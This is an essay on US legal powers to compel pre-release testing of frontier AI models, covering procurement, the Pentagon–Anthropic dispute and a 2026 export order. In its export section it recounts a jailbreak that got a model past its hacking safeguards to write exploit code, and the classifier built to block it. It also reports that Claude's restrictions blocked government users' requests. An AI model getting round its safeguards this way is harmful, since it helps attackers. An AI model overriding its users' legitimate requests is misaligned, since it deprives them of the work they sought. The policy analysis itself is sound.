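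The department would need evidence for that, which would normally come from a test. Zhang and Henderson say that the department could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs if it suspected a leak. A subpoena could plausibly produce existing outputs and test records, but, as with an FTC demand, it is unclear whether the government can make a company create new ones. The department has so far tested models in cooperation with developers. Its nuclear security specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet with Anthropic in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

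Developers have a practical reason to agree. Only people with the right clearance can tell whether a model's answer contains real weapons data, so a developer that refuses help may not know whether releasing its model would break the law. That gives the department some influence over a release and, in an extreme case, a way to stop one in court. It is not a general power to require testing, and there is no equivalent for hacking or biological weapons.

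### Regulating uses or regulating models

One could argue that these laws together make separate government testing of models unnecessary. Hospitals, airlines, carmakers, toy companies and banks answer to regulators who know their industries, and a model used in one of those industries is subject to its rules.

Apart from the nuclear law, the rules apply to a product or service that a company has decided to offer. The risks that worry people about frontier models, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, can arise without such an offer. If a criminal uses a general assistant to break into a hospital, the rules for medical devices don't apply, because nobody offered the assistant as a medical device. Anand and colleagues report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South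 Korean banks. If that happened to an American bank, its examiners could inspect the models the bank buys, but the Bank Service Company Act wouldn't cover the model the hacker used. Some of the models that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 were unreleased, so they weren't yet part of any industry.

People who would rather regulate uses argue that harm happens when somebody does something with a model, and that only then can a regulator judge how much error is tolerable. A model that gets one fact in a hundred wrong may be fine for drafting emails but unacceptable for setting drug doses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, takes this approach in its framework for examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests that a simple program with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.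 A general test before release could not have shown which is riskier, because the risk depends on what the bank allows the software to do.

Rules about use also protect against models that no US agency will test before release. A bank that can recover quickly from an attack is safer whether the attacker used an American model or one downloaded from China.

This reply is convincing about accidents in businesses that choose how to use a model and are accountable for the result. It is much weaker when the user is a criminal who will never apply to a regulator, or when a model does something nobody asked for. Prosecutors can charge a hacker under existing criminal law, but only after the attack and only if they can find the hacker. Testing can reveal a model's ability to help with such an attack beforehand, but the sector regulators could all do their jobs perfectly without ever running that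 test.

### What each regulator could do to the example developer

In the table, the answers about tests, access, release and penalties assume that the product meets the condition in the "Reaches the model?" column.

| Regulator | Reaches the model? | Order tests? | Demand access? | Hold back release? | Punish refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Only if the maker intends a medical use | Yes, for devices that need review | Yes, by inspecting the maker | Yes, for the medical version | Yes, if the maker sells without permission |
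| FAA | Only as part of an aircraft | Yes | Yes, through certification | Yes, for the aircraft | Yes, mainly by withholding a certificate |
| NHTSA | Only as part of a vehicle | Carmakers certify their own vehicles | Yes, in an investigation | No, but it can order a recall | Yes |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Only inside a consumer article | Yes, for children's products under a safety rule | Yes, by inspecting the factory | Yes, for an untested children's product | Yes |
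| FCC | No, only the equipment | Yes, for radio emissions | Yes, to the equipment | Yes, for the equipment | Yes |
| Bank regulators | Only as a covered service to a bank | Arguably, for that service | Yes, to the service | No | Mostly through the bank |
| Energy Department | Only if it would disclose nuclear weapons data | Probably not | Perhaps, by subpoena | Yes, if a court grants an injunction | Yes, for unlawful disclosure |

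The example developer is about to release a hosted assistant with no stated medical purpose, and it isn't selling an aircraft, car, toy or radio. None of these regulators can stop the launch unless the model would disclose nuclear weapons data. If a bank later signs up to have the model process its loan applications, examiners may inspect that service, but the developer could still refuse to let CAISI test its next model.

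## Testing as a condition of selling to the government

The federal government also buys AI models, and as a customer it can ask for tests that no regulator could order. An agency does this by writing a testing requirement into its solicitation, the public invitation to bid for a contract. Companies that object to the requirement can choose not to bid, and those that do bid accept it and include the cost of testing in their price.

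A testing requirement in a federal contract is binding once both sides sign. If the company skips the tests, the agency can end the contract for default and record the failure where other agencies will see it. Serious misconduct can lead to debarment, which shuts a company out of federal contracts, usually for up to three years. A company that lies about its test results to get paid can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

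All these penalties follow from a promise the company chose to make, so a purchasing condition doesn't compel testing in the sense used here. It may still be effective. The Institute for Law & AI lists conditions on federal funding among the particularly promising existing tools for overseeing frontier models.

A company with plenty of other customers can realistically refuse testing and give up federal sales, but refusing is much harder for a company that depends on federal contracts, or when officials threaten to turn a company's private customers against it.

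### What federal buyers ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, issued two AI memoranda on April 3, 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It requires pre-deployment testing for "high-impact" uses, such as those affecting health, safety or access to government services, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. "Deployment" here means the agency's own use, and the agency must do the testing, so a model might have been on public sale for a year before an agency tests whether it can sort benefit claims fairly. An agency without access to the underlying model can query it from outside or send the vendor test data to run.

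The second memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), governs agencies' purchases of AI and doesn't require testing before public release.

A third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December. It carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions to its contracting officers. The December memorandum doesn't require testing before public release either, and it addresses political bias, not hacking or biological weapons.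 Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, has written a stronger term. Its clause on large language models took effect on October 19, 2026, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause lets the government run "automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, which could presumably include hacking ability. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The clause generally covers only AI that the government is buying, not a contractor's internal tools.

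The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That could help testers, because a developer's standard terms may forbid customers from trying to break its safeguards. But neither account mentions a right to a version of the model with the safeguards removed.

GSA's June draft came closer to testing in advance. It would have required contractors to announce a planned material change to a model at least 30 days beforehand, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). An agency could have used that month to test the new version. The October clause gives a contractor seven days to disclose a change that materially weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful, according to Will. This seems to allow notice after the change. Even the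 June draft would have protected only the government's own use.

Military and intelligence agencies have separate instructions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, 2026, three days after the President signed Executive Order 14409, calls for rigorous testing of the AI systems that these agencies adopt. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. It also tells the agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay", which may leave little time for testing. It doesn't require developers to test anything before public release. It mentions joint red-teaming exercises only with "willing" companies.

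Under NSPM-11's unusually broad sanction, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation arrangements. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the policies will become contract requirements. A supplier that kept refusing to let the Pentagon test a model it was buying could plausibly lose its contracts under this sanction. A developer that refused to let CAISI test a model no agency had adopted would have a good argument that it had not acted against the memorandum's testing policy, which covers only adopted systems.

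Congress has followed the same approach in its annual defense bills. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to develop a department-wide framework for those assessments by June 2027. The framework covers models the department uses, regardless of when their developers released them to the public.

Agencies often buy much the same models as everyone else, so testing a model for a government buyer could reveal a danger to the public. But under all these terms, that danger could be discovered after the model's release.

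### Could a contract cover models the government doesn't buy?

The government could try a much bolder contract term, requiring contractors to test every model they release, including models no agency buys. Because most leading American developers sell to the government, this could cover much of the industry without a new law.

A single agency would have trouble justifying a contract term that requires tests of a company's unreleased models. Under section 3306 of title 41, a civilian agency's solicitation may restrict bidders only as far as the agency's needs require or another law authorizes. A company can challenge an excessive restriction before bids are due. An agency buying a model to summarize tax letters needs that model to work, but would struggle to explain why it needs tests of the company's unreleased coding model.

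A President who wanted a testing requirement in every federal contract would probably rely on the Procurement Act of 1949. Section 121 of title 40 lets the President prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry out the Act, which aims to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying and supplying what it needs. Courts therefore look for a link between the policy and economy or efficiency in contracting.

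The best precedent for a broad condition is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had required companies seeking large government contracts to follow his guidelines for restraining wages and prices, which covered a company's business generally, not just its government work. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the policy because lower wages and prices would probably reduce what the government paid. It also cautioned that the Procurement Act didn't give the president unlimited authority.

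President Biden tested that limit in 2021, when he required many federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. The administration argued that healthier workers would mean fewer absences and delays. Several states sued, and district courts blocked the mandate while the cases continued.

In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the states would probably win. It contrasted a general vaccine requirement with the restrictions an agency might set for a particular project. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023). In its reading, the Act concerns how efficiently the government buys things and doesn't let the President regulate contractors' workers to make the contractors more efficient.

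These were preliminary rulings, and the Eleventh Circuit narrowed a nationwide injunction to cover only the parties to the case. The Ninth Circuit disagreed with both courts and upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). President Biden revoked the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

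A court following the Sixth or Eleventh Circuit would probably reject a "test every model" term, though the government would have a better chance in a court that read *Kahn* generously. The arguments for the term are reasonable. A developer's models share training methods and often code, so a flaw in one may warn of a flaw in the next. An untested model that broke into federal networks would also cost the government money, whoever had bought it. But these arguments resemble the one that failed in Georgia and Kentucky, because they rest on a benefit to the whole country, with savings to federal purchasing as a side effect. In *Kahn*, by contrast, the government expected to pay less for what it was buying.

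A narrower term would be much easier to defend. An agency could announce that it will buy only models that CAISI tested before their public release, a condition that concerns the history of the product it is buying. The agency would need to explain why testing before public release protects it better than testing before its own use. It might answer that earlier testing leaves more time to fix flaws before attackers learn to exploit them. A developer that wanted the sale would have to accept testing before launch, but it could still release the model untested and give up the federal business.

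### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a company refuses a term. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, not about testing, but a company that refused a testing term might face the same treatment.

In January, Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans and refused the new language on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later appeals court opinion.

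Hegseth responded on social media that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A company can turn down the Pentagon's money, but few could easily survive losing every customer and supplier that also works for the Pentagon. If Hegseth's statement had taken effect as written, exclusion would have been nearly the same as compulsion.

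The government's lawyers soon described a narrower restriction, telling the court in California that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Section 4713 defines this as a risk that someone may sabotage or manipulate a product to spy on its users or disrupt its operation. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might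 lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Anthropic sued in California over the first designation and in the D.C. Circuit over the second. It argued that the Pentagon was retaliating against it for insisting on safety limits. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy Claude if it didn't meet the military's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government argued that Anthropic's influence over how its models behaved was itself a security risk.

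On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under section 3252 and held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

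By contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that this created a security risk. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. Judge Henderson, who wrote the *Vinyl Institute* decision on chemical tests, dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

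On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The section 4713 exclusion remains in effect in the meantime.

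If the ruling survives, the Pentagon could try to exclude a developer for refusing a testing term that it considered essential, but it would still have to show that the refusal fits the definition of supply-chain risk. Refusing a test isn't sabotage, but the Pentagon could argue that it can't rule out hidden behavior in a model it has never examined. A developer excluded for publicly criticizing mandatory tests would have a stronger case, since even the D.C. Circuit majority distinguished a refused contract term from a company's political views.

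The Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems and cost Anthropic a lot of money, but neither statute let it order a test of Claude, inspect an unreleased version or delay a launch. Anthropic kept its two bans and continued selling to other parts of the government. On October 27, GSA expanded an agreement that gives federal agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude usage (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

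### Two developers with different customers

The example developer has no federal contract for its model, so no agency can use purchasing terms to order tests, demand access or hold back its release, which is 30 days away. If the developer refuses a test, agencies can decline to buy the model, but that isn't a penalty for breaking a legal duty.

A second developer might earn most of its income from federal agencies and plan to replace the model they use with a new one. Its contracts can apply to the new model before its release if they cover upgrades. They can require specific tests and give officials access to the model, perhaps including a version without safeguards, if the developer agreed to those terms. An agency that wants to add such a term to an existing contract will usually have to negotiate for it or wait for renewal.

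An agency can also refuse to switch to the new model until it passes, but that alone doesn't stop the developer from selling the model to everyone else on day 30. A contract could require the developer to delay public release, though a term that reached so far beyond the agency's own use would invite the objections raised in the vaccine cases. If the developer broke that term, the model would already be public, and the agency's usual remedies would be to end the contract and claim damages.

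Refusing a test could still ruin this second developer. It might lose its main customer, and other agencies would see the default on its record. Its managers would probably accept almost any test the government proposed, even though no statute required them to bid.

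## Export licences and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

A developer that loses its government customers can still sell to everyone else, but an export order can cut it off from most of the world. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic the most restrictive action in the history of American AI policy. The department issued the order without ordering a test, and Anthropic hadn't refused one.

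### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence. BIS mainly requires one for items on a control list, for certain foreign buyers and for certain uses, such as making missiles.

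If a company in California gives an engineer from India the source code for a controlled product, the regulations treat that as an export to India, even if the engineer works in the same building. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply if the recipient is a US citizen or permanent resident.

BIS usually adds an item to the control list by publishing a rule. To act quickly, it can instead send one company an "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters normally concern dealings with specific foreign parties,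 and BIS often follows them with broader public restrictions.

A company that ignores such a letter risks a civil penalty under the Act for each violation, of up to $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A person who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

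### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending computer systems.

In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US officials had told the company that they would treat the release as the first test case for Executive Order 14409, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

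Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On June 12, officials called Anthropic. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

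At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a license before the company exported either model or released it to any foreign person, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

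Anthropic and the government disagree about what led to the order. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. Rozenshtein quotes his account, which says that the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

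Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

Outsiders can't tell who is right about the phone calls. Anthropic has offered better public evidence about the severity of the flaw. It later reported that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a trick that worked for a harmless task would also work for a harmful one, but they haven't published evidence that it did.

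On June 18 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they also asked whether other available models had the same ability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let the company's own foreign staff use it again. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

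### What CAISI tested and what Anthropic promised

To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests) to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique over 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

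CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the Commerce Department, because those safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic doesn't say that CAISI checked whether other models could do the same things as Fable 5, and it presents that comparison as its own work. So the public still doesn't know whether any government tester agreed with Anthropic on this question, which was the most important one in June.

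Anthropic also promised to give the government more early access to future models that substantially advance what AI can do in areas relevant to national security. Government testers will be able to evaluate each model's abilities and safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff and some of its computing power. Anthropic didn't say how long the testers would have, and it didn't promise to delay a release if the results were bad.

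In a June 26 letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that his June 30 letter cited further commitments, including to look for and report security risks and to work with officials on release protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments.

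The reported terms don't expressly require Anthropic to submit its next model for testing, but the company would take a large risk by releasing it without letting CAISI see it. Other developers can't easily work out what the government expects of them. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, complains that the two sides settled the matter through private letters, without publishing a standard for what triggered the order or what satisfied the government's concern.

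### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order depends on the claim that Anthropic exports something when, for example, a customer in Toronto types a question to a model running in a Virginia data center and reads the answer. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export, and their conclusions differ depending on whether they consider the model's weights, its answers or the customer's access to it.

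The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced models to the control list. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and adopted a policy of not enforcing it. But a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who handle them, not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warns that this could bar some of the researchers the company needs to fix the problem that worries the government.

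The model's answers do reach the customer. Under the regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, so Rozenshtein thinks an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool could arguably count as technology. This would justify a control on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. The Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but didn't mention individual answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone develop.

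Lutnick's order therefore seems to depend on treating access as an export, which conflicts with BIS's past statements. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software in the cloud isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies still rely on those opinions, which remained on the bureau's website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a 2016 rule, BIS also said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology.

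Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival copy much of what a model can do, the difference between access and possession seems small.

The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing and compares it to the treatment of object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work backward from object code to the source code, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States isn't a deemed export. The comparison works well for foreign users in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending them controlled software in any form can be an export. Anthropic doesn't send them the software, however, so Commerce would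 still have to explain what was exported.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network when the Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the debate that existing controls on physical exports "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill went to the Senate the next day, and Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no further action by early June.

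Five months before Lutnick's letter, a large majority of the House voted for a power that he claimed to have already. The vote is useful evidence for a challenger, but a vote in one chamber in 2026 can't change the meaning of an act passed in 2018, and members were thinking mostly of Chinese companies renting American chips. If the bill became law, Commerce would have a much stronger case for cutting off foreign users, though it would still have to show that a model is an item under the 2018 act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* does not require any testing.

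Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because the regulations don't cover published technology and software. The Harvard Law Review suggests that this exception might apply. If access to Fable 5 counts as receiving its technology, Anthropic had made that technology available to almost anyone willing to pay, which is arguably close to publishing it. The argument would have been weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and it wouldn't apply to an unreleased model.

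### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Even if access is an export, Lutnick needed a legal ground for requiring a license. One ground he cited was section 744.22 of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced that section in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) to keep American products away from military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. Paragraph (b) lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that they will end up with one of those agencies.

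That risk was plausible, since foreign spies would want to use a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cites anonymous sources for a possible concern that a group linked to China might use the jailbreak to reach Mythos. But Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person and organization in the world. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Commerce could answer that a narrower order wouldn't have worked, because Anthropic couldn't tell an ordinary foreign user from a Chinese intelligence officer pretending to be one. That is a fair practical point, but an order this broad is hard to reconcile with the word "specific".

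Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. This provision may help the government because it expressly allows interim controls imposed "by informing a person that a license is required". But the controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the identification process must include public notice and comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required process before restricting the two models and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process.

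Congress seems to have allowed the quick letter only for controlling a technology that the government has already identified, although the government might reply that a control isn't "interim" if it has to wait for a lengthy public process. No public record suggests that Commerce had identified Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in this way. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before the letter became public, thought that the government had a plausible legal framework. The Harvard Law Review, which had the letter's text, called the legal backing novel and uncertain. Commerce's case looks strong for employees who handle the weights and weak for ordinary customers, especially foreign customers inside the United States.

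### A lawsuit without a ruling

A court nearly had to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order thrown out. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company argued that no statute gave Commerce this power and invoked the major questions doctrine. It also said that losing access to Fable 5 was threatening its survival.

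Legion dropped the case after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, a question no judge answered. A future plaintiff may find it harder to win than the order's weak points suggest, because Congress exempted decisions under the Act from the usual law for challenging federal agencies. The plaintiff would mainly have to show that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, and couldn't win just by arguing that the order was unreasonable.

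The government's other emergency powers seem less suited to compelling pre-release testing. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most sanctions, bars controls on "informational materials", as the Harvard Law Review points out. Rasser notes that in February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had based on emergency powers. The Communications Act lets the President close or take over communications facilities in wartime and some other emergencies, but that power covers networks and transmitters and includes no provision for evaluating the software people use through them.

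### A power to stop that can lead to a test

The Export Control Reform Act does not require companies to test their products for dangerous abilities. But it lets Commerce refuse an export licence, and a company that badly wants one will often agree to a test. Anthropic let CAISI examine its new safeguards during the shutdown and promised more testing of later models.

Commerce could formalize this through BIS, which can attach conditions to an export license and so could require a CAISI evaluation before the developer gives foreign customers access. For the developer, this would resemble FDA approval of a new drug. But a drug company can learn what evidence it needs from the statute and FDA's guidance, while Anthropic had to negotiate with officials who hadn't published any criteria.

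Under section 744.22, a testing condition on an export licence would have to relate to the risk of foreign military-intelligence use. A test of hacking ability or of safeguards against hackers would qualify fairly easily. BIS can also send letters about exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, so tests for biological or chemical dangers might be possible too. BIS would find it much harder to justify making a licence depend on tests of whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves or treats job applicants fairly.

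The threat of a letter may be enough to make a developer cooperate. OpenAI confirmed its limited GPT-5.6 launch on the same day that Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best product in an afternoon.

Threats like this could also make voluntary testing worse. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, and Maldonado makes a similar point about companies that are open about their vulnerabilities. Inviting government testers in before launch didn't protect Anthropic. A developer could conclude that it should tell officials as little as possible, or equally that Anthropic's mistake was failing to reassure them quickly enough on June 12.

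### Before release, and for Americans only

Anthropic received its letter three days after launch, but Commerce could send one before a release. BIS regularly uses these letters to stop shipments that haven't happened yet, and the regulations don't require a product to be on the market. In some ways the department's legal position is stronger before release. The developer can't argue that it has already published the model, and foreign engineers may be working directly with the weights, the part of the model that export law covers most clearly. A letter limited to the weights could disrupt the final weeks of development without relying on the disputed theory about access.

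The department would have more trouble with the facts. It needs to find an unacceptable risk of diversion, and in June it had a report of a specific jailbreak. For a model that no outsider has tested, the best evidence of that risk would come from the test the developer was refusing. Officials would instead have to rely on the abilities of earlier models, the developer's own records or intelligence about foreign attempts to obtain the model. Those might be enough, particularly if the new model were clearly more capable than Mythos 5.

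Timing matters even more for a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, because nobody can recall the model once others have copied it. Maldonado therefore argues that any evaluation requirement for such models should apply before publication. The government has so far left openly published models out of its export restrictions, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

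A developer can avoid the power almost completely by serving only US persons, including citizens and permanent residents. If it keeps the model on American servers, checks every user's status and lets no foreign employee handle the weights, it isn't exporting anything, even on Commerce's broad reading. Lutnick's letter also covered "in-country" transfers, which the regulations define as transfers within a foreign country, so the term doesn't cover sales within the United States.

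Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users at short notice. A developer that had prepared for such an order could, in principle, have kept its American customers. But the necessary checks would inconvenience individuals and be a bigger problem for companies, because American banks and hospitals usually have foreign employees. Lutnick had to address this problem in his June 26 letter by explicitly exempting the approved organizations' foreign staff as a category. The developer would also lose its overseas revenue, which investors might not tolerate for long.

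### The example developer gets a letter

Suppose the example developer receives an "is informed" letter on day 5 of its 30-day countdown, and an official mentions that a CAISI test would help its licence application. The power to require an export licence clearly covers the weights of an unreleased general-purpose model, but it is doubtful whether it covers customers' access to the model. It doesn't cover use of the model by US persons alone.

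Commerce can ask for tests as a condition of an export license, but it can't order the developer to run them, and the developer can decline and go without the license. It also can't demand that the developer hand over the model for CAISI to test. It can require exporters to produce records and other information, which would probably include existing test results, but arguing that "information" covers three weeks of red-teaming would meet the same objections as under the Defense Production Act.

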